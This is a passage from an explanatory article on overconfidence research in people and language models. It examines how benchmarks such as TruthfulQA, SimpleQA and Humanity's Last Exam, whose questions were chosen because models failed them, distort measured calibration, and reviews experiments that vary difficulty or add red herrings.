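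### Weak points in the review

The corrected slope is too uncertain to refute the theory. It is −.20 with a margin of .27, which is compatible with both no effect and a slope of almost −.5. Even that margin may be too narrow, because the 34 data points come from only 17 independent samples. Each sample appears twice in the analysis, once with each half of its questions used to measure accuracy.

Using both corrections together adds to the problem, as Juslin and colleagues acknowledged. Splitting the questions can make a real slope look flatter, and the estimate of response error may include some real bias. Each correction is reasonable, but if both remove slightly too much, little of a real effect will remain.

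Juslin and colleagues also defined selected samples loosely. They counted a sample as representative only if the study explicitly described a population and a random draw from it. They counted every other sample as selected, including those from studies that didn't explain where the questions came from. Some of these may have been as good as random. They argued that such mistakes would only make the two groups look more alike, so the real difference could be larger than the one they found.

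That argument holds only if the studies are otherwise similar. Most early researchers who sampled at random were testing the theory that people are calibrated on random samples, and they may have preferred topics that people know well, such as the populations of cities. Griffin and Tversky chose voting rates and education levels, and their samples were much harder. If topic affects overconfidence, some of the difference between the two groups of studies could come from the topics rather than from random sampling.

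Seventeen of the 35 representative samples came from the Uppsala laboratory where the review's authors worked. Many of the Swedish selected samples came from another group, in Gothenburg. The difference between selected and representative samples was larger in the Swedish studies, but it was also significant in the others, which were mainly American. The main result is therefore unlikely to depend on one laboratory or country. However, the comparison at equal difficulty rests on only 12 representative samples.

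None of these problems is likely to explain the whole 8-point difference, especially since Juslin's 1994 experiment had already compared chosen and random questions from the same reference class. They matter more for the claim that the hard-easy effect nearly vanishes, because that claim depends on one laboratory's data and two corrections.

### Subjects, people and answer formats

Klayman and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion in their 1999 paper, *Overconfidence: It Depends on How, What, and Whom You Ask*. They found little overall overconfidence with two-alternative questions. But people were more overconfident on some subjects than on others, and these differences did not follow the difficulty of the subjects. Some people were also consistently more overconfident than others.

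These findings limit what either side can claim, because a researcher who draws questions at random from a single subject could find overconfidence, underconfidence or neither.

The answer format made a much larger difference. Participants can choose between two options, or they can give a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile. If they are well calibrated, nine in ten of these ranges will contain the true value. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites several experiments, including those by Klayman and colleagues, in which fewer than half of the ranges did.

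The usual amount of question selection cannot explain such a large gap. With a retention ratio of 0.7, roughly the average in the pooled review, ranges that should contain the answer 90% of the time would still contain it about 86% of the time. For that to fall to 50%, question-setters would have to keep every question that people would get wrong but only one in nine of those they would get right. Almanac questions about quantities may be more slanted than two-alternative questions, but probably not that much more.

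Random error is a more likely explanation. Suppose a person's knowledge of a quantity follows a bell curve, and they give a range of the right width for 90% confidence but centre it in the wrong place. If the centre is off by one standard deviation, the range will contain the answer only 74% of the time. Juslin and two other colleagues found in 1999 that most of the difference between answer formats could come from how random error affects each one. They also found a modest bias specific to ranges, which they attributed to people starting from a best guess and not moving far enough from it. Giving such narrow ranges is still a mistake, because people who knew how unreliable their estimates were would give wider ones.

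### Which forms of overconfidence survive

Don Moore and Paul Healy argued that researchers had used "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one really did, as when a student who got three of ten questions right believes they got five. Overplacement is wrongly thinking one did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, as when someone gives too narrow a range for an estimate.

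The usual method, asking people how confident they are in each answer, can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur overrates both their performance on that question and the accuracy of their knowledge. Moore and Healy found that roughly 74% of studies of overestimation used this method. The debate over random samples had therefore mostly been about a measure that combines the two.

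To measure overestimation separately, researchers can ask people for their total score. Moore and Healy explained the errors in these estimates with a model in which people combine what they expected before the test with an imperfect feeling for how it went. If $m$ is the score a person expected, $y$ is the score their feeling suggests and $\alpha$ is the weight they give to the earlier expectation,

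$$\text{estimated score} = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)y$$

Suppose someone expects to get 5 out of 10 on a test, and afterwards estimates their score by giving that expectation a weight of one third and their feeling about how they did a weight of two thirds. If the feeling is accurate, they will estimate 7 when they got 8, and 3 when they got 2. They underestimate their score on the easy test and overestimate it on the hard one, even though they have combined the information sensibly. The students in Konstanz fit this pattern, since they estimated 27 correct answers out of 50 on the city pairs when they had got about 36.

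People know even less about how others did, so they rely more on their earlier expectation to estimate others' scores. If they give that expectation a weight of two thirds, they will estimate that others got 6 on the easy test and 4 on the hard one. They will therefore think they did better than others on the easy test and worse on the hard one. Overestimation and overplacement tend to appear on opposite kinds of test, and neither is a general tendency to think too well of oneself.

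Overprecision does not reverse in this way. Moore and Healy report that its size depends on how researchers ask the question, but that no way of asking made people less sure than they should be. In 2004, for example, Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin found less overconfidence when people judged how likely a given range was to contain the answer than when they produced a range themselves.

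Overprecision can make the other two errors smaller. A person who trusts their feeling about a test too much gives less weight to what they expected beforehand, so on average their estimate is closer to their real score.

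## AI tests built from questions that models failed

Most question-setters in the psychologists' studies slanted their tests without meaning to. AI researchers, by contrast, often choose questions because models fail them, and they publish the rule they used. Readers can therefore check which models, and how many, had to fail a question for it to be included, whereas a hand-picked quiz has no such rule to check.

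### TruthfulQA's filtered and unfiltered parts

An early example is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. Its 817 questions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, invite answers based on common misconceptions. The researchers first wrote questions that they expected some people to answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and threw out most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without trying them on the model.

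The main results concerned truthfulness, not confidence. The best model at the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones.

The 380 questions in the second part of the test were not filtered using any model's answers, but the writers had practised on GPT-3 and were looking for more questions of the same kind. They were in much the same position as the participants in Juslin's 1994 study, who slanted a test just by choosing questions that seemed worth asking. Comparing the two parts can show the effect of removing questions that the model answered correctly, but neither part is a random sample of a defined population.

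### SimpleQA and one wrong answer in four

OpenAI used a looser rule for SimpleQA in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* describes how the company's human trainers wrote short factual questions, read four answers to each from OpenAI models, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the work, all four answers came from GPT-4 models with different release dates. Towards the end, the team replaced one of these models with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in slightly easier questions.

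One wrong answer in four attempts is an easy requirement to meet. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one of four attempts wrong. That falls to 34% if its chance of answering correctly is 90% per attempt, and to 4% if it is 99%. The rule therefore mainly removed questions that GPT-4 could answer correctly every time.

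GPT-4o got 38% of the final 4,326 questions right. To check whether the test was hard only for OpenAI's models, the researchers also ran Anthropic's Claude models, which had played no part in the filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right, and they concluded that the questions were probably hard for leading models in general. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, and GPT-4o only 1%. On the questions each model attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. Claude may have skipped the questions it found hardest, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the filter lowered GPT-4o's score more than Claude's.

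When the researchers asked OpenAI's models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it, though larger models did so less. When o1-preview answered each question 100 times, the frequency of its most common answer roughly matched its accuracy, even though its stated confidence was too high. Both measures used the same selected questions, so selection can't explain the difference between them. Selection could still have affected both, because on a random set of questions the frequencies might have been lower than the accuracy.

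In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics and corrected unreliable answers. SimpleQA's original filter still applies, because each remaining question had been answered wrongly at least once by an OpenAI model. The main score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, and doesn't measure stated confidence.

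### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* used a much stricter filter. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, submitted questions to a platform that immediately tried each one on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

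The platform logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. The exam's website calls the attempts "submissions", but one question could account for several of them. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the author to change the question, for example by adding answer options. The filter therefore affected how people wrote questions as well as which questions passed. Contributors also had a financial reason to keep trying, because the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

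Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the 13,000 questions, and the organisers and a smaller group of reviewers approved the best. After the first release, the organisers removed questions with errors that readers reported. They also looked for questions that a model could answer with a search engine but not without one, and removed those that were easy to find online. After some replacements from a reserve pool, there were 2,500 public questions and a separate private set.

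### Calibration errors at launch

The organisers tested eight models on the final questions, including four models they had used to filter the questions. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini only the questions without images.

| Model | Part of the filter | Correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 |
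| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4% | 80 |

These are root-mean-square errors, and with so few correct answers they must come almost entirely from overconfidence. The scoring rules may have added a little, because the grading program recorded 100% confidence when a model gave none.

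The average error was 86 points for the four models used to filter the questions and 80.5 for the others. If the filter had mainly selected for errors peculiar to those four, the others should have done much better. But Grok 2, one of the others, did hardly better than GPT-4o, one of the four. The models may have shared misconceptions, or nearly all the questions may have been too hard for any model of the time. Only shared misconceptions would make a calibrated model look badly overconfident.

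The filter models were also answering questions they had already failed. The organisers explain that these models scored above zero partly because their answers vary randomly and some guesses are lucky. But o1 still got only 8% right, so it failed most of the questions again, and the second attempt closed little of the gap that the filter had created.

### Why the errors fell from o3 onward

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34, less than half that of any model in the launch table. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* They work at Scale AI, which created the exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. They reported mean confidence as well as accuracy, so an overconfidence score can be calculated for each model.

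| Model | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | +85 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | +83 | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | +59 | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | +35 | 34 | 36 |

The overconfidence score fell by 50 points from o1 to o3, with 12 points due to higher accuracy and 38 to lower confidence. Both models answered the same questions, so if the only change had been that the filter fitted o3 less well than o1, accuracy would have risen but confidence would have stayed the same. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the model.

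Lower confidence does not necessarily mean better judgment, because on a test where models are usually wrong, a model can reduce its calibration error just by stating lower numbers. For the last column, Han and colleagues replaced each stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. The error for o3 was 36 with random numbers and 34 with its own confidence, which was not a significant difference. Judging by eye, they also found no strong link between o3's confidence and its accuracy.

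The researchers then gave the models GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems. o3 got 96.7% right but was only 84% confident, so it was underconfident by about 13 points. o1 and o3-mini were 100% confident and right about 96% of the time. When the researchers also asked the models to explain their confidence, o3's confidence rose to 90%, although it still gave no explanation. o3 did respond somewhat to difficulty, since it was 29 points less confident on the exam than on GSM8K. But part of its improvement on the exam seems to reflect lower confidence on every kind of question.

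### The scores of late 2026

Accuracy has risen a lot since then. On the late-2026 leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the top model answers 54.8% of questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39. The next two answer 46.5% and 46.4% correctly, with calibration errors of 20 and 51.

A model that claimed 100% confidence every time would have a calibration error about equal to its percentage of wrong answers, so its error would fall as its accuracy rose, even though its confidence never changed. The table uses this error as a comparison for the leaderboard's top three models, two models from the tables above, and three that *HLE-Verified* tested on the original questions without images.

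| Model | Correct | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56 | 60 |
| Leaderboard, third | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Leaderboard, second | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Leaderboard, first | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Gemini 3 Pro and the third-ranked model have much lower errors than GPT-4o, mainly because they got more questions right, but their errors are still close to what they would be if the models had always stated complete certainty. The second-ranked model is as accurate as the third on the same questions, yet its error is 31 points lower. Because their accuracy is the same, the filter affected both about equally, so the difference must come mostly from the confidence they stated.

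Higher accuracy is harder to interpret. A model that knows more will correctly answer more of the questions that earlier models failed, so better models and a weaker filter are partly the same change. But a filter based on old models can still be strong for a new one. As a rough illustration, suppose the 70,000 attempts were separate questions, and a new model would get half of the 13,000 surviving questions right and 98% of the 57,000 discarded ones. It would be right on 89% of the whole pool, but about 85% of its errors would be on the surviving questions. Its retention ratio would be about 0.12.

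If that ratio were the same at every confidence level and the model were calibrated on the whole pool, it would be right on only about 52% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence. The effect would be smaller if the model were already less confident on the questions that older models had failed. The organisers could check this by running new models on the discarded questions, if they kept those questions and the questions have sound answers.

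In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, its regularly updated edition of the exam, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. If the organisers judge a question easy because current models answer it correctly, they are again removing questions that models can answer, this time based on newer models. Calibration errors could then rise even if the models stayed the same.

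### How a filter gathers wrong answer keys

A model's recorded failures include questions where the model was right and the official answer, or key, was wrong. If 20 of 1,000 questions (2%) have wrong keys, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly will fail 98 of the 980 sound ones. It will also appear to fail each of the other 20 unless its answer matches the wrong key. If it matches none of them, a test-maker who keeps only the failures will have 118 questions, 17% of them with wrong keys.

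As a model improves, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of its recorded failures. The share is about 4% for a model that answers half of the questions correctly and 67% for one that answers 99% correctly. These questions also distort measured calibration, because a correct answer given with 95% confidence adds 95 points of apparent overconfidence when the key is wrong.

SimpleQA's designers estimated the test's error rate by having a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. After excluding mistakes by the trainer and the grading program, they found problems with 2.8% of the questions, mostly ambiguous wording, conflicting sources or more than one correct answer. GPT-4o got 61% of the questions wrong, so faulty questions can explain at most about one in twenty of its failures. For a model that got 90% right, they could explain up to about three in ten.

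Humanity's Last Exam was more likely to have wrong answers in its key because its questions needed specialist knowledge and were accepted only if several models failed them. Reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later audited samples of 300 questions and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. About 19% of attempted submissions had passed the model filter. If the later review let through sound and faulty questions equally often, faults in just 3% of attempted submissions would have been enough to produce the 15.4% rate.

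### What the audits found

Estimates of the exam's error rate depend on the subject and on how many experts have to object for a question to count as faulty. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The exam's organisers examined questions in biology, chemistry and health and found disagreement on about 18%, after several reviewers had checked each question and its writer had replied. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question that a single expert objected to.

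HLE-Verified, from researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Experts first checked each question and answer, with help from AI models, and accepted 668 without changes. They corrected another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answer keys. The accuracy gains imply that the researchers changed the wording or the answer of about a quarter of the questions they used to compare models.

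They then tested models on both editions. The table gives calibration errors for all questions without images, and for those with a corrected wording or answer.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 36 | 63 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 32 | 59 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 49 | 74 | 45 |
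| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 46 | 70 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 73 | 63 | 83 | 47 |

With Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max included, the average calibration error on the full set fell from 56 to 47. Accuracy rose by about 9 points, while mean confidence hardly changed. Faulty questions therefore seem to account for roughly a sixth of the original calibration error, and may account for more, since 689 uncertain questions remain.

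When errors in the wording of questions were corrected, the models' confidence rose by between 2 and 11 points, which suggests that the faulty wording had lowered it slightly. An error in the answer key can't lower a model's confidence in this way, because the model is given only the question.

After correction, the changed questions had a lower average calibration error than the full set (37 compared with 47), and the models got more of them right. Selection could explain this. Many of these questions had passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong, not because models couldn't answer them. The corrected questions are therefore closer to questions chosen without regard to whether models fail them.

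But the way the researchers made the corrections could produce the same result. They used AI models to attempt the questions, suggest repairs and check the repaired versions, although human experts made the final decisions. They also said that consistent failure by several strong models could prompt experts to look at a question again. Experts are therefore more likely to recheck a question when its answer key wrongly marks models as incorrect than when it wrongly marks them as correct. Some corrected answers may also lean towards the answers models already gave. Both problems would exaggerate the improvement. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained about as much accuracy as its competitors, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it.

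### A comparison of standard and hard tests

Researchers can also look for the effect of difficulty by giving the same models two sets of tests, as Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) did with twelve models in *Beyond Confidence*. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale and subtracted accuracy to get an approximate overconfidence score.

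| Model | Standard tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | +.108 | +.372 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −.025 | +.196 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +.102 | +.340 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +.157 | +.331 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +.252 | +.492 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy was larger on the hard tests for all twelve models, by 22 points on average. Claude was slightly underconfident on the easier tests and clearly overconfident on the hard ones. This looks like the hard-easy effect that psychologists found in people, but the two sets of tests differed in much more than difficulty.

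The "standard" tasks all came from BIG-Bench, an older collection of tests for language models, and included naming chemical elements, unscrambling words and finding a checkmate in one move. The "hard" tasks came from other tests that the researchers considered challenging for leading models, and included competitive programming, moral judgments, questions in languages such as Zulu and Wolof, and 824 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Part of the hard set had already been filtered to remove questions that models could answer. Because the researchers did not sort one pool of questions by difficulty, the 22 points reflect the combined effects of difficulty, subject, format and selection.

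Scoring adds further uncertainty. The researchers rescaled each model's ratings so that the lowest it had used became 0 and the highest became 1. If a model's ratings ranged from 5 to 10, a 7 would count as 40% confidence, although it might have stood for something closer to 70%. The researchers also accepted answers to the questions from Humanity's Last Exam only if they matched the official answer exactly, and acknowledged that this may have been stricter than the exam's own grading. If exact matching rejected some correct answers, it made models look more overconfident on the hard set.

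The researchers also asked the models how much effort each task had taken, and treated low effort as a prediction of success. On the hard tests, Claude's gap was +.196 using confidence ratings and −.060 using effort ratings. GPT's was +.372 using confidence and +.257 using effort. The questions and answers were the same, so the choice of rating alone moved the gap by about 26 points for Claude and 12 for GPT.

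### A "hallucination rate" that leaves out correct answers

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reports a "hallucination rate" that people can easily mistake for a measure of overconfidence. Its test of factual recall lets models decline to answer. To calculate the rate, the firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and finds the percentage that it answered wrongly instead of declining. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 39% of the questions right, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%.

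GPT-5 failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate of 81% means that it gave wrong answers to 81% of those questions, or about 49% of the whole test. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index equal to the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In late 2026, the firm gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46, so the model answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, and in October the firm put its hallucination rate at 11%.

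| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 93% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to the same share of questions, but their hallucination rates are 26% and 69%. Haiku's rate is low mainly because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. When it did answer, it was right no more often than GPT-5. Fable answered far more questions correctly, so its rate is calculated over fewer questions.

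A calibrated model's hallucination rate can rise as it learns. For example, a model might answer 600 of 1,000 questions with 95% confidence and decline the other 400. It gets 30 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 30 out of the 430 questions it got wrong or declined, or 7%. If a later version answers 900 questions with the same 95% confidence and accuracy, it gets 45 wrong and declines 100, so its rate is 45 out of 145, or 31%.

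A model can also get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know, even if it knows very little. In an earlier 2026 version of its rankings, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. The rate is more informative when models have similar accuracy. GPT-5 and Grok 4 got the same share of questions right, so GPT-5's higher rate (81%, compared with 64% for Grok 4) shows that it guessed more often when it didn't know the answer.

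A model that guesses isn't necessarily overconfident. It might answer a question while being only 20% sure, and say so if asked. The hallucination rate doesn't use stated confidence, so it can't distinguish that model from one that believes its wrong answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for confidence on 500 questions from this test, but they combined the results with those from the other hard tests when they calculated the gap.

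## Experiments that change difficulty or add a trap while holding the task fixed

The hard tests that Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave to twelve models differed from the standard ones in more than difficulty. Other researchers have kept the task the same and changed one thing, by making a question harder, adding a misleading passage to it, or changing who appeared to have given the answer. The choice of questions can't explain a difference in results between two versions of the same question.

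### Six question sets, from easy to hard

Michael and colleagues first ran a broader comparison, testing eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions under a preregistered plan. The table shows the results averaged across models.

| Question set | Task | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a US college entrance exam | 94% | 82% | −12 |
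| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic problems from a law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging answers that the researchers supplied | 52% | 69% | +17 |

These rows average 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, so the published overall figures of 88% and 79% must come from weighting some sets more heavily. Confidence exceeds accuracy by a similar amount either way, 7 or 9 points. On the two easiest sets, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident.

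The same 86 law school problems were very easy for some of the eleven models tested and very hard for others. Four models got at least 95% of them right and were underconfident by 2 points on average. The other seven got only 37% right but were 78% confident, which made them overconfident by 41 points.

### Setting difficulty with life tables

The six sets still differ in subject and format. Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. In a typical question, the model is told that an American man has lived to at least 25. It then guesses his age at death and estimates the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The 808 questions vary in the person's sex, the age already reached and the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A narrower margin makes the question harder, and the model is given the margin before it answers.

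The researchers didn't compare the guesses with the deaths of real individuals. They used US Social Security life tables to calculate the chance that each guess would be right. If $k$ is the guessed age and $r$ the margin,

$$\text{chance of being right}=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex and current age lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that a person who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a guess of 80 with a margin of 1 year, the sum covers deaths at 79, 80 and 81.

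With a 1-year margin, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a 20-year margin, they were 80.5% confident and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. The overconfidence score fell from +24.6 to −11.5 because the chance of being right rose by 82 points and confidence rose by only 46.

The researchers calculated each question's difficulty from the life tables, as 1 minus the best possible guess's chance of success. They didn't use any model's answers, so selecting questions that models had failed can't explain the effect. Shared luck can't explain it either, because they scored each guess by its exact chance of being right, rather than as right or wrong. Random errors in stated confidence should mostly cancel out over the nearly 200 questions at each margin. They can't cancel completely near the ends of the scale, but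 errors as large as those Juslin and colleagues estimated for people would explain only about 2 points at either extreme.

The rest of the effect is a real insensitivity to difficulty, which Michael and colleagues explain by describing confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. Random noise alone would not shift the averages this far, so the models must also have an imperfect sense of their odds of being right. As in Moore and Healy's account of people's estimates, a model that knows little about those odds may do well to keep its confidence near a typical value, but it will make the same errors on new questions.

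Insensitivity to difficulty also makes the average overconfidence score depend on the test. The models averaged +7 on LifeEval, but they would have averaged about +25 with only the 1-year margin and −11.5 with only the 20-year margin. A filter that leaves harder questions can therefore make such a model look overconfident even if none of the questions is misleading, because it exposes the model's existing insensitivity to difficulty.

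### Reasoning models and chat models

Michael and colleagues compared five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models. For each model, they estimated how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence fell as much as the chance of success did, and a slope of 1 means confidence hardly changed.

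| Model | Type | Average chance of being right | Mean confidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54% | 57% | .05 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54% | 54% | .19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54% | 50% | .33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 54% | 64% | .19 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 55% | 60% | .60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53% | 80% | 1.00 |
| All five reasoning models | | 54.2% | 53.5% | .168 |
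| All six chat models | | 52.8% | 66.5% | .732 |

The models differed much more in confidence than in accuracy. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, and ten of the eleven models came within 4 points of that. Mean confidence ranged from 50% to 80%. Claude Haiku 3's confidence stayed close to 80% whatever the margin. GPT-4o was overconfident by only 5 points on average, but its slope of .60 shows that large errors in both directions partly cancelled out.

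Some reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. The researchers used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to check the written reasoning for signs of this. The check found strong evidence in 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3, but in almost none from the Claude models or GPT-4o. Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models, because a gap remains among answers that showed no sign of using the tables. On these answers, the slope was .18 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model (692 answers), and .60 for GPT-4o (706 answers).

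Reasoning also seems to improve calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that ordinary models became better calibrated on both sets of questions tested when researchers showed them three examples of slow, step-by-step thinking and asked them to reason in a similar way. One model, Qwen3, was also better calibrated with its thinking mode on than off.

A model's answers can reflect a problem's difficulty better than its probabilities do. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models seven rewordings of the same maths problem and measured how often each model's answers disagreed. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that failed it. Disagreement correlated with difficulty at about .55, compared with about .25 for a measure based on the probabilities the model gave to each word as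 it wrote. Disagreement still tracked difficulty among the problems the model had solved. A model may therefore behave differently on hard problems even if its stated confidence hardly changes.

### Newer models

The models that took LifeEval are now old, and some of their successors are better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, calibration error fell from 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four models answered the same questions, so question selection alone doesn't explain the change. But accuracy also rose by more than 10 points in both cases, and an unsigned error doesn't show whether the newer models adjust their confidence better to difficulty. Progress was uneven, since the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 34 points, the highest of the fifteen models.

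*Blind Spots* (2026) gives more direct evidence about difficulty. Recent models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting them, on an easier set and a harder set. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell, so their overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. It rose from +13 to +15 for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model, and from +38 to +41 for the small Qwen3.5-9B. Most of the overconfidence was already there on the easier set. This is a weaker test than LifeEval because the harder set contained different tasks.

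### Asking for confidence without an answer

Most tests collect a model's answer and its confidence together, but Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, collected them separately. They showed a model ten questions and asked only how many it could answer correctly. They asked for the answers in a separate prompt. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level.

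For comparison, they also had models answer ten questions and then estimate how many they got right. Asking for the estimate alone reduced the average calibration error from 25 to 14 points for Llama 3 70B, from 39 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and from 18 to 13 for GPT-4o.

Lower confidence explains much of this improvement. On college biology, where Llama and Claude got about 90% of the questions right, their calibration errors rose from 5 and 8 points to 17. The researchers acknowledge that the method can cause underconfidence on easy questions. Only GPT-4o became clearly more sensitive to difficulty, while Llama and Claude kept giving similar estimates for easy and hard sets.

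The effect of the wording can be larger than the gap researchers are trying to explain. Xu and colleagues tried both methods with GPT-4o on 100 questions from SimpleQA, whose makers had used model errors to filter the questions. GPT-4o got 36% right each time. When it answered first, it expected to get 78% right, a score of +42. When it only estimated, it expected 25%, a score of −11. The filter was the same both times, so it can't explain the 53-point difference. The difference also doesn't show how much the filter had added, because the model's confidence on ordinary questions could differ from both estimates.

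Asking a model for its confidence before it starts a task doesn't always prevent overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro estimated an average 99% chance of success before attempting software tasks, but succeeded on 22% of them.

Xu and colleagues also concluded that models respond less to difficulty than people do. They found that the estimates of participants in Moore and Healy's experiments rose and fell more with actual scores than the models' estimates did. But they couldn't obtain Moore and Healy's questions, so the people and the models took different tests, which could explain some of the difference. The flat estimates from Llama and Claude are still striking without the comparison to people.

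In another experiment, they told the models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The models stated more confidence as experts and less as laymen, although their accuracy hardly changed. A model's stated confidence can therefore shift for reasons unrelated to the question or what the model knows.

### Adding a red herring to the same problem

LifeEval makes questions harder in a way the model can detect. The difficulty of a misleading question is hidden, and researchers can test the effect of such questions by adding a trap to an ordinary problem. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) used 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in a version with a red herring and a version without one. The red herrings, typically about 37 words long, looked relevant but changed neither the correct answer nor the method needed to find it.

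Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request to explain their answer, producing more than 45,000 scored responses. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%. Thirty-seven models did worse with it, and the largest drop was 27 points.

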